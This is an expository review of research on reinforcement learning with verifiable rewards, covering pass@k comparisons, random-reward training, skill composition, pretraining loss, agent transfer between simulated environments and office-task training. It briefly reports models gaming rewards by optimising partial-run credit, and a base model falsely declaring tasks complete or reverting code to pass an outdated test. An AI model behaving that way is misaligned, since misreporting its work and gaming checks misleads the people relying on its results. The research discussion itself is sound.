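| | Practice problems, pass@1 | Practice problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
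| After 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After 150 steps, pass@1 on new problems had more than doubled, while pass@256 had fallen by only 0.8 points, or about seven problems. Training thus made the model much more reliable but barely changed the number of problems it could solve at all. Three of the five other algorithms compared ended slightly above the base model on the same test, and all six ended slightly above it on MATH-500, so the claim that base models consistently outperform trained ones at large *k* is too strong for these runs.

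Longer training made the drop in pass@256 clearer. By step 450, it had fallen by 5.2 points on new problems. The model had by then trained on the same 2,000 problems about 29 times, and its pass@1 had become much higher on those problems than on new ones. Some of the drop may therefore come from repeated training on a small set of problems. Yue and colleagues left open whether training on a much larger scale could eventually enable a model to surpass its base model.

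The study also compared which problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On about 50 consecutive programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

One objection is that a model given so many attempts can succeed by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer for about 64% of the problems. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the AIME problems that each model got right less than 5% of the time. The base model had sound reasoning on five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model on four of six. Programming tests are much harder to pass by luck, and the pattern was the same on them.

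Even so, it is not easy to say what counts as sound reasoning. One of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct finds how many of a town's 900 residents own all four items in the problem. The method and the answer, 73, are right, but the model makes two arithmetic mistakes that cancel out. It adds the ownership figures to 1,924 instead of 2,024, and then writes 805 instead of 905.

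The paper has less evidence for its broadest conclusion, that every reasoning path of the trained model already exists in the base model. The base model assigned quite high probability to the trained model's answers, but the test covered only 16 answers to each of two problems.

Since GRPO learns only from the model's own attempts, practice would plausibly stay close to the base model. Yue and colleagues point out that there are vastly more possible texts than possible moves in Go, so the model depends on its pretrained habits to produce anything sensible. Attempts that stray far from those habits are usually nonsense and receive no reward. Imitation does not have this limit. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every *k*. SFT damaged other abilities in the experiment by Huan and colleagues, but it can add reasoning that the model would not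 have found by itself.

### When reliability amounts to a new ability

The difference between reliability and ability is clearest on short problems and starts to disappear on long ones. Suppose a job has 100 steps, all of which must succeed, and the model cannot undo a mistake. With an 80% chance of success at each step, it would finish about once in five billion attempts. If training raised that chance to 98%, it would finish 13% of the time. In practice, training would have given the model a new ability, even though its chance of finishing was never zero.

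Real tasks also require a model to choose which skills to use and in what order, and researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches that. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills and then set problems that needed two of them together. The models often scored above 69% on each skill alone, but in almost all cases they failed to combine them. When a problem needed a different strategy from the practised one, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. Yuan and colleagues reached a more hopeful result in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. Reinforcement learning taught their model, which could already apply two functions separately, to apply one to the result of the other.

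*Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved a model on long chains of calculations only when the model had already seen short chains, which may account for some of the disagreement. The calculations are in a finite field, a number system with a fixed number of elements, and each result feeds into the next. One model had seen some two-part chains during SFT, and reinforcement learning then improved it substantially on chains of three to five parts. Another model had learned the same individual calculations but had never seen a chain, and reinforcement learning on the long chains did not improve it at all. *Select and Improve* acknowledges that this is in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues, whose model needed only the separate skills.

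*Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing mathematics problems so that the answer to one becomes an input to the next. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the original problems scored 40.3% on three-part problems, compared with 69.4% when its training included two-part problems. The gain for a 30-billion-parameter model was 20 percentage points. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, whereas practising skills one at a time may not be enough for tasks that combine them. These results favour training on the long agentic tasks that developers now use over training on isolated exercises.

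Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied this learning in more detail using Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The expression (3 + 5) × (7 − 2) = 40 is balanced because each half is a separate calculation, while 3 + (5 × (7 − 2)) = 28 is unbalanced because its steps are nested on the right. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on and used structures they had not met in training. They mastered shallow, balanced structures first and remained weak on those that nest to the right. Park and colleagues argue that pass@k misses this learning because it measures only whether models reached the target, not how they did so.

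These results weaken the strict version of the claim by Yue and colleagues, because they show that a model can learn to combine familiar parts in ways it has not practised. This still falls some way short of general intelligence, since the parts were already familiar, all of the tasks are mathematical, and *OMEGA* found little sign of new strategies.

### Training on random rewards

If RLVR mostly brings out abilities a model already has, the reward may not need to be correct. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) tested this by rewarding answers at random. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders. On that model and test, rewards with no information about which answers were right produced nearly three quarters of the gain that correct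 rewards did.

Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, which was newer than the model.

One explanation for score gains under random rewards is the clipping in GRPO's formula. With the limit at 20%, a single update can raise a token's probability from 1% to only about 1.2% before the incentive stops. A token that already has a 90% chance cannot rise by 20%, so the limit never affects it. Clipping could therefore favour whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in code, and doing so more often might raise its scores. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes part of this, finding that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are and does not supply a useful learning signal.

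Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only training with correct rewards gave stable gains. These results are strong evidence that memorised problems inflated the original result. However, *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, because the studies used different prompts, settings and models, and some found gains outside the Qwen family.

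*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to measure how much a model can improve without feedback about correctness. In one test, the "questions" were strings of random tokens. Training went very differently depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before them. The instruction alone was apparently enough to bring out mathematical habits that training could then strengthen.

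Because random rewards can also raise scores, a higher score on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a model has learned any mathematics, especially if it is a Qwen model. Correct rewards may still be useful. A convincing experiment needs a second model family, fresh problems and a comparison run with random rewards.

Correct rewards can also mislead. Researchers have tested RLVR on two problems in which every instance has a single best solution. Activity scheduling requires fitting in as many activities as possible without overlaps, and the longest increasing subsequence problem requires picking the longest rising series from a list of numbers without reordering them. Scores improved under several reward designs, but often because the model had strengthened a superficial rule of thumb rather than learned a new way of reasoning. Such a rule might well fail on a related problem, and a grader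 that checks only the final answer would not detect that the model was relying on it.

### What the model must already be able to do

The starting model also matters because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. In a group of eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is pass@8. That chance is about 34% for a model that solves the problem 5% of the time, but less than 1% for a model that solves it 0.1% of the time.

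*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, by Lu and colleagues, fits this picture. It compares RLVR with SFT on Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, using three levels of causal questions. An associational question might ask how likely patients who take a drug are to recover. An interventional question might ask what would happen if doctors gave the drug to everyone, and a counterfactual one might ask whether a patient who recovered would have done so without it. Lu and colleagues trained models on some levels and tested them on others.

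RLVR generalised better than SFT, both within and across levels, but only for certain combinations of model size and training level. The benefit depended on how well the model could reason before training. Models that started out competent enough became better at marginalisation, which means summing over the variables not mentioned in a question, and made fewer mistakes in the intermediate calculations. Their gains were largest on the more complex questions. The earlier experiments on separate subjects provided little evidence about model size, and this one suggests that size matters when it determines whether a model can initially reason well enough to benefit from RLVR.

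This also makes it harder to say whether reinforcement learning creates ability or brings out what the base model already has. The competent models improved their method and did better on kinds of question they had not practised, but they needed some existing ability to build on.

### Frontier models have better base models too

Frontier models have progressed since late 2024, when developers began to use RLVR heavily. This looks like the strongest evidence for RLVR, but a new model usually has a new base model as well as new post-training, so a higher score could come from either.

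Pretraining loss can partly separate the base model's contribution from that of reinforcement learning. It measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, and it is lower when the model gives more probability to the words that come next. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to OpenAI, which had just published the losses of its base models.

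For a long time those losses hardly improved. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes the small gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates the figures from Kaplan's post. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model, with a loss of about 0.88, but scored only 137.

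So something other than pretraining added about 22 points on that index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of this gain to reinforcement learning, which seems right but incomplete. The reasoning models also wrote far more before answering, and Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computing power per answer all arrived within a few months of each other. *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an essay from October 2025, argues that reinforcement learning improves answers of a fixed length only modestly and that most of the benefit comes from letting the model think for longer. The two effects are hard to separate because a model has to learn to use the extra length well, and R1-Zero learned to do so through reinforcement learning.

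Epoch AI also found that progress sped up on three of the four measures it examined, but not on WeirdML V2, where a model has five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. It suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of setting. If so, the gains were less general than they appear from the other three measures, although a single benchmark is weak evidence.

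In 2026 the base models began to improve quickly again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Across 13 base models, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post that released the data, Pachocki (2026) says that other methods of building AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining. This view is notable because Pachocki is chief scientist at OpenAI, which has invested heavily in reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from much smaller models. The loss curve doesn't prove the claim, because it leaves out post-training.

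OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the sharp bend in the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. On LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once, which would make the improvement real but partly a one-off.

Better prediction may also not lead directly to better performance. The composite indices did not begin to rise faster when the loss began to fall faster. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note that tentatively suggests this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. If so, some of what post-training achieves by letting a model reason at length might overlap with what a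 better base model can do directly.

The best attempt to quantify the split uses open models, whose loss outsiders can measure. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov predicted the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 from their release dates and their base models' losses. With base-model loss held fixed, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The open-weight frontier rose by 13.3 points a year, so improvements outside the base model accounted for about 52% of its gain (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code or on web text, which counts slightly against Ord's worry.

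RLVR's share is probably smaller than 52%, since that figure also includes the effects of imitating stronger models and reasoning for longer. As Ivanov says, it is unclear whether the split would be the same for the leading commercial models.

Dividing the credit between pretraining and reinforcement learning is also somewhat artificial, because their effects multiply. Suppose better pretraining raises a model's chance of solving a hard problem from 0.1% to 1% per attempt. Its pass@1 barely changes, but the chance that a group of eight attempts contains a success rises from 0.8% to 7.7%, so the same reinforcement learning has almost ten times as many opportunities to learn from that problem. The eventual gain would show up after post-training, and someone who saw only the finished model would probably credit all of it to reinforcement learning. For models released in 2026, a broad improvement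 over the previous version is therefore not by itself evidence that training on checkable tasks generalises.

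## Agents moved between five simulated environments

In most of the experiments so far, a model wrote one answer to one problem, but the developers' bet is about agents. Xi and colleagues tested how well agents perform in new environments. They trained a model in one simulated environment, measured how much it improved there, and then tested it in four others it had not trained in.

The experiments used GRPO to train two Alibaba models that could already follow instructions, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which have 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each score below is an average over eight attempts at every test task, which reduces the effect of luck.

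### The environments

The tasks come from *AgentGym* (2024), a collection of environments for language-model agents, and the training software from its successor, *AgentGym-RL* (2025).

| Environment | Task | Actions | Reward | Training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Buy a product that fits a description | search, click | graded | 3,930 |
| SearchQA | Answer questions using a search engine | search, answer | all or nothing | 4,000 |
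| TextCraft | Make a Minecraft item from recipes | get, craft, check inventory | all or nothing | 444 |
| ALFWorld | Do household chores across several rooms | go to, open, take, heat, clean and others | all or nothing | 2,420 |
| BabyAI | Reach or pick up objects in a grid world | turn, move, go to, pick up and others | graded | 810 |

The model receives all five environments as text, but the texts differ greatly. WebShop pages are long and full of product details, and choosing well among the products takes some knowledge of the world. BabyAI gives a few sentences about the objects within a seven-by-seven field of view. SearchQA, TextCraft and ALFWorld require a strict action format, and ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens." for every invalid action, with no hint of what went wrong. BabyAI is more forgiving, and after each move it lists the actions that are valid at that moment, such as "turn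 left" or "pickup red ball 1". The other four environments do not, as Xi and colleagues describe them.

### From easy tasks to hard ones

The training generalised very well within an environment. Xi and colleagues split the tasks into easy and hard by how well the untrained 7B model did on them. Training that model on easy shopping tasks alone raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. The same procedure with household tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 21.4 to 89.7.

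Scores on hard search questions improved much less, from 10.4 to 21.1. This is probably because much of the difficulty in the shop and house environments is learning how the environment works, which easy tasks teach as well as hard ones. Knowing how to use the search box helps less with an obscure question.

Training also reduced the number of turns the agents needed. After training on easy grid-world tasks, the 3B model averaged 4.2 turns per task, down from 10.8. Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones, but this order gave the best overall score in only five of their ten comparisons.

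### From one environment to another

Those results are all held-in. The next table shows how the 7B model scored in every environment after training in just one. Held-in scores are in bold, and the last column gives the average change across the other four environments.

| Trained in | Shopping | Search | Crafting | Household | Grid world | Held-out change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |
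| Shopping | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| Search | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| Crafting | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| Household | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 | +3.1 |
| Grid world | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** | −3.2 |

Agents gained an average of 41.5 points in the environment they trained in, ranging from 14.9 for search to 65.4 for household tasks. In the other environments, they gained an average of 3.4 points. Fifteen of those 20 scores went up, so some transfer is real, but more than half of the total gain in other environments came from the grid world, where training in any other environment helped. Excluding tests in the grid world, the average gain in other environments drops to 1.7 points.

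The largest gain came from training on search and testing on shopping, where the score rose from 28.6 to 47.1. Xi and colleagues found that the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar and got a page of irrelevant products. The model trained on search questions picked out the key details, searched for those and found the right item. This is much like the in-between possibility described at the start, since a habit carried over to an environment where it was useful. Useful habits did not carry over from every environment. The model trained on household tasks kept repeating nearly the same query when given a search question.

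The biggest loss was in the same column. Training in the grid world cut the shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3.

The 3B results make it harder to say which environments are good to train in. Crafting transferred best at 7B, but at 3B it was the only environment whose average held-out change was negative (−0.7). Grid-world training *raised* the 3B model's shopping score from 15.3 to 28.4 and cut its household score from 13.2 to 4.5. Xi and colleagues give one score for each combination, without error bars, and the grid-world test has only 90 tasks. Chance may therefore explain some of the smaller differences, but it is a less likely explanation for the fall from 28.6 to 10.3.

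### Did the list of valid actions cause the fall?

Xi and colleagues attribute the fall to the list of valid actions that BabyAI prints at every turn. They argue that because the model could always choose from this list during training, it came to depend on it and became worse at reasoning over long tasks, so it failed when it had to find valid actions by itself. They attribute the weak transfer *into* the household and search environments to strict checking of actions and sparse feedback.

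The explanation is plausible, but the 3B model practised with the same list and got better at shopping. It is also unclear how much the environments differ in this respect, because the prompts in *AgentGym* have shopping and household agents choose from a list of available actions too. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version of the household environment in which every observation comes with an updated list. If Xi and colleagues kept the shopping prompt as it was, their grid-world model also had a list of available actions when shopping.

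Students in a Stanford course tested the idea directly for a project by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in the grid world twice, once with the list at every turn and once with only a few fixed examples of how to write an action. Success in the grid world rose from 27.3% to 32.1% with the list and to 32.3% without it. Success on household tasks stayed at 1.3% in both cases.

They then removed the list at test time. The model trained with it dropped about five points to 27.3%, while the untrained model dropped more than eight. So in the grid world, training did not make the model more dependent on the list. Adding a similar list to the household tasks did not help either.

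The project is much less informative about transfer. A score of 1.3% is one game in 80, so it could hardly fall. The students did not test shopping, where the collapse happened, and they used the model size at which Xi and colleagues had seen shopping improve. They trained each version once, and it gained only five points in the grid world, compared with about 25 for Xi and colleagues' 3B model. This evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that the interface is not the cause. Settling the matter would require the same experiment on the 7B model, with shopping as the test.

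The students' explanation is that the grid world rewards heading straight for a visible object, whereas household tasks require a search. When asked to heat an apple, their trained model opened the fridge, found no apple, picked up a potato and got stuck trying to use that instead. But the untrained model did just as badly overall, so the training may not be the cause.

### Learning an interface instead of a task

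Other experiments show that agents can become dependent on an interface, at least when they learn by imitation. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed the actions but left the tasks and the description of each action unchanged. AgentLM-14B, which had learned from recordings of a stronger model, scored 61.2 on a shopping benchmark with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with meaningless symbols. GPT-3.5, an ordinary chat model, scored 46.0, 56.4 and 50.5 in the same three conditions, so AgentLM did better only with the original names.

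Reinforcement learning seems to do less of this damage. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewrote a set of software tools in many ways that allowed the same actions but required the model to call them differently. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on the original version, where its success rate rose from 77% to 82%. It did not get worse on any of the rewritten versions they tested.

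It did not learn to handle the hard versions, though. In one, the model had to look up a tool's methods and arguments before using it, and its success rate rose only from 7% to 13%. When training rotated through seven versions, the success rate rose to 75%. On four existing benchmarks, the model trained on seven versions gained an average of 3 points with the kinds of interface it had practised on, but only 0.3 points with other kinds.

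### A different model, and mostly losses

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one environment at a time and repeated every experiment three times. The environments were shopping, household tasks, a simulated science laboratory and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. Of the 18 held-out scores they report, 16 were lower after training, whereas Xi and colleagues had found gains in 15 of 20.

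The original Llama model almost never succeeded at the shopping or laboratory tasks, so the researchers first gave it some practice in both. Some of the decline they later measured was therefore in skills the model had only just learned. For example, when a model that had briefly practised shopping then trained on Sokoban, its shopping score fell from 34.4% to 15.0%.

Even so, Sokoban was one of the better environments to train in. It preserved other abilities better than the more realistic household tasks did, so a grid format doesn't by itself damage an agent's other abilities. The researchers suggest that it helps when an environment requires long plans and gives the model a lot to read. They tested the effect of more reading by adding irrelevant text, such as a mention of a household monitor showing a shopping page. Average held-out performance improved in all six comparisons. For instance,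 a model trained on shopping scored 25.8% on household tasks with the extra text and 17.0% without it.

Reasoning before each action mattered more in some cases than in others. After training on household tasks, one model scored 30.5% on shopping when it reasoned step by step, and 1.0% when it was trained and tested without reasoning. Its household scores differed far less, so a model trained without reasoning can apparently learn behaviour that works well in one environment but is useless in another.

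### Training in one environment after another

A developer can avoid much of this problem by training the model in every environment that matters, provided that training in a new environment does not erase what the model learned in the previous one. Xi and colleagues tested for such forgetting by training the 7B model in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs.

The agent forgot little, with its score in the first environment falling by an average of 2.0 points during training in the second. Its shopping score went from 86.5 to 86.3 after training on crafting. The largest drop was in crafting, from 80.9 to 71.6 after training on search. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that a model forgets less when training changes it less, and in the experiment by Huan and colleagues, reinforcement learning changed a model less than imitation did.

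After training in one environment and then a second, the model scored 2.3 points lower in the second, on average, than when it trained there alone. It scored higher in five of the 20 pairs. Xi and colleagues nevertheless write that these scores matched or exceeded those from training in the second environment alone. If the first environment had taught a general skill at acting and correcting mistakes, one might expect the model to do better in the second. Some scores were already close to 90, which left limited room for improvement, but search was at 46 and did not benefit either.

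The order of training affected scores in environments the model had not trained in. Training on grid world and then search gave a crafting score of 40.6, while the reverse order gave 25.0. Grid-world training again lowered shopping scores, cutting the crafting-trained model's from 38.3 to 23.0. But the search-trained model lost only 2.7 points and stayed well above the untrained model, so the harm depends on what the model has learned before.

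Training on a shuffled mixture of all five environments gave final scores similar to those from training on them one after another, though longer sequences of environments caused some noticeable forgetting of search and household tasks. Either method works for someone who needs an agent that can do all five jobs. Neither run can show transfer, because no environment was held out for testing.

Training on each of the 20 pairs of environments left three others in which to measure transfer. In those three, the trained models scored an average of 3.8 points higher than the untrained model. The average gain was 3.4 points after training in a single environment, so adding a second hardly increased transfer.

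That result counts against the bet on varied training, but a proper test would require much more. Developers train in far more than two environments, and transfer might appear only with that much variety, or in larger models that have more useful habits to draw on. The evidence is fairly consistent that models of 3 to 8 billion parameters trained in one narrow environment become very good at it. The effect on their performance elsewhere is usually small, sometimes harmful, and hard to predict from the training environment alone.

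## Office-task training that improved coding scores

Small models trained in a single environment improved little elsewhere, but frontier developers train much larger models on far more varied work. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues came closer to those conditions in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), where they trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 363 office tasks, none of which involved software engineering. The model's scores then rose on five outside benchmarks, including two that test programming and command-line work. The authors work for Surge AI, which sells training environments to AI developers.

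### The tasks and the teacher

The tasks cover 27 categories of office work, using spreadsheets, documents, slides, calendars, web browsers, file systems and command-line terminals. In one task, the model draws up a course schedule under a credit cap, using only courses at a certain level. In another, it compiles a library catalogue from a workbook. A successful run usually takes 30 to 40 turns of tool use. A Python program then inspects the result, such as the files the model produced, and counts how many of the task's criteria it meets.

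Before training, the Qwen model rarely completed a task, even in four attempts. Reinforcement learning provides no useful signal when every attempt fails, so Mehta and colleagues began with imitation. They ran Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 on the 363 tasks, kept 3,000 runs that scored above 0.9 out of 1, and trained the Qwen model to reproduce them. They then trained it on the same tasks by reinforcement learning, with eight attempts at each. The algorithm, GSPO, resembles GRPO but compares probabilities for a whole attempt instead of for each token.

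Both stages used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Mehta and colleagues chose it partly because earlier research had found that it erases less of what a model has already learned.

### Partial credit, and credit for effort

The reward was the share of criteria met, *g*, with a minimum for runs that met fewer than half of them:

$$r = \begin{cases} g & \text{if } g \ge 0.5 \\ \max(g, e) & \text{if } g < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

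The minimum, *e*, depended on effort. A run earned 0.05 for each of its first six tool calls, 0.05 for finishing normally and 0.05 for using several different tools, so *e* could reach 0.40.

A run that makes a dozen calls to several tools, finishes normally and meets one criterion in ten receives a reward of 0.40 instead of 0.10. A run that does the same but meets four criteria in ten also receives 0.40. Among weak attempts, the reward therefore mostly encouraged the model to use its tools and finish, and did little to encourage accuracy.

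This made many more tasks usable. In a trial with four attempts per task, only 16.8% of tasks produced a complete success, but 82.7% produced at least one reward above zero. An earlier version rewarded the opening portions of a run separately, but the researchers dropped it because the model learned to do well on those portions instead of completing the job.

### Gains outside office work

The table gives scores before and after the whole procedure, in percentages, from one attempt per task with the model's randomness switched off.

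| Test | What it tests | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New office tasks | 40 tasks like those in training | 10.0 | 27.5 | +17.5 |
| Toolathlon | long jobs across many applications | 22.2 | 31.8 | +9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | resolving issues in code repositories | 20.5 | 26.3 | +5.8 |
| τ²-Bench | serving a simulated customer | 54.8 | 60.1 | +5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 | calling software functions | 55.7 | 59.2 | +3.5 |
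| Terminal-Bench 2 | difficult command-line jobs | 44.9 | 47.7 | +2.8 |

Mehta and colleagues treat the first row only as a check that the training worked, because it is a held-in test. The SWE-Bench Pro result is the most informative. After training, the model solved about 192 of the benchmark's 731 problems, up from about 150, although the training included no code repositories.

The training seems to have helped more with managing a long task than with getting a single function call right. On BFCL-V4, scores rose by about five points on the parts that involve acting as an agent or holding a conversation over several turns. They fell slightly on two other parts, one of which tests for hallucination.

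### How the model worked differently

To find out what had changed, the researchers compared runs by the two versions of the model on the same tasks, mainly those the model had failed before training and passed afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 traced where each pair of runs diverged, and the researchers checked its reports against the full records. They describe four differences.

The trained model was better at working out what a step required. In one Toolathlon task, the models had to calculate conversion rates for an online shop's experiment. The base model divided clicks by store views and got rates above 100%. The trained model worked out that clicks came before store views and divided store views by clicks.

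The trained model also made better use of the information it found. When a workbook contained formulas, the base model treated them as missing data and discarded figures the report needed. The trained model reopened the file to read the formulas' calculated values.

The trained model kept to the original requirements while fixing smaller problems. On the course-scheduling task, the base model noticed the rule about course levels, broke it while correcting the number of credits, and then declared that the schedule met every rule. In a programming task, both models had to change code to preserve certain control characters, but an old test in the repository required the opposite. The base model changed the code back to pass the test, while the trained model recognised that the test was out of date.

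Finally, the trained model checked its work against other data. On the library task, it compared two views of the workbook and confirmed that both contained the same 347 authors. The base model wrote a partial file of 44 books, read the file back and reported that the catalogue was complete.

The researchers also measured behaviour on all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, so the evidence does not rest only on selected examples. The share of runs that included a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. The model looked things up about as often as before, but the share of retrieved text that it had already seen fell from 22.5% to 14.3%. The average number of lines it added to a repository fell from 415.5 to 111.7. The increase in testing is stronger evidence of improvement than the fall in added lines, because shorter changes are not always better and a few runs that added enormous files could account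 for much of that fall.

These habits are very similar to those described at the start for the middle possibility, between general intelligence and specialised competence. If the model had learned only to use one set of office tools, it would have been unlikely to run tests on other people's code.

### Doubts about the inference

This was a single training run, and Mehta and colleagues do not claim statistical significance. If the SWE-Bench Pro tasks are a random sample and the two scores are independent, the 5.8-point gain has a standard error of roughly 2.2 points, so the choice of tasks probably does not explain it. A second training run might still have turned out differently. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2 is much less certain, since 2.8 points is only two or three of its 89 tasks. The office tasks also included work in a terminal, so the command line was not new to the model.

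A bigger problem is that the gains may have come from the teacher, Kimi K2.6. The Qwen model imitated 3,000 of Kimi's runs before one pass of reinforcement learning over 363 tasks, with eight attempts at each, or about 2,900 attempts in total. The experiment was not designed to show which stage produced the gains. Kimi has presumably had plenty of programming practice, and it may work through spreadsheets in the careful way it learned from code. If so, the Qwen model might have picked up programming habits by imitating it, and the experiment would be weaker evidence of what office practice can teach.

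To separate these explanations, someone would need to test the model both after imitation and after reinforcement learning. Using a teacher that had never practised on code would be even better, though such a model may be hard to find.

The reward for effort also complicates the result, because it directly encouraged the model to use tools and finish its runs, and the researchers did not repeat the experiment without it. In an earlier evaluation, the score on Toolathlon's office tasks rose from 0.0% to 16.5%, which may partly reflect a greater tendency to produce a finished file. But the reward included nothing about running tests or keeping to the original requirements. Toolathlon's finance score also rose, from 25.0% to 35.1%, and the base model had already been completing some of those tasks.

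Toolathlon is also the least independent of the five benchmarks. Surge modelled its tasks on Toolathlon, reused some of the benchmark's tool software, and considered Toolathlon scores when choosing the base model and the teacher. No Toolathlon task or grader was used in training, but the familiar tools could help explain why the gain on Toolathlon was the largest.

Surge also benefits commercially if people believe that environments like its own teach general skills. The paper describes its limits fairly openly, which makes it more credible, but an independent group should repeat the experiment.

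All five benchmarks test whether a model can do a job with tools over several steps or call those tools correctly, and none tests knowledge of a subject such as law or medicine. The results are therefore decent evidence that working habits can carry over from office tasks to programming, but no evidence about general intelligence in the stronger sense.

### An earlier experiment in one simulated company

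The same group had already found transfer from a much narrower set of tasks. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, as a customer-support agent for a fictional retailer of computer parts. The simulated company has more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and products, and the agent has 23 tools for working with them.

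Some mistakes that stronger models made there show what such an environment might teach. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to find every order for a product in November. The search tool, which could return at most ten results, returned ten, going back only to 18 November. GPT-5.2 reported those ten as the full list. An agent that learned to suspect missing results when a search reaches its limit would do better in many other jobs.

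The group trained GLM 4.6 with GRPO on 1,000 tasks, making 16 attempts at each. A language model graded each final response against expert-written criteria, and the reward was the share of criteria met. On 150 new tasks in the same company, the model met every criterion 36.76% of the time, up from 25.37% before training. On other benchmarks, scores rose by 6.8 points on Toolathlon, 7.4 on the retail part of τ²-Bench and 4.5 on a part of BFCL that tests several function calls at once.

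This training method did not involve imitating a teacher, so the experiment avoids the main doubt about the later experiment, but it is weaker in other respects. Customer service for a computer shop is very similar to the retail part of τ²-Bench, and a result on one part of a benchmark is less informative than a result on the whole. None of the three outside tests involves repairing a code repository.

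Mehta and colleagues suggest that the quality, diversity and realism of the environment produced the transfer, but showing this would require a comparison with a poor, uniform or unrealistic environment. Their result counts somewhat against the idea that variety is essential, since all 1,000 tasks took place in one company. Their model was about 50 times larger than the largest that Xi and colleagues used, and it may have had more useful habits for the training to strengthen.

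### From eight domains to two

Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, tested the effect of variety more directly. They taught Qwen3-8B by imitation to work in a command-line terminal and divided about 3,500 practice environments into eight domains. They then used reinforcement learning to train separate models on all eight domains, six, four, or only two (debugging and systems). The table shows the percentage of about 300 new tasks that each model solved, and omits the separate columns for software building and text.

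| Domains practised | Debugging | Systems | Data | Graphs | Numerical | Security | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
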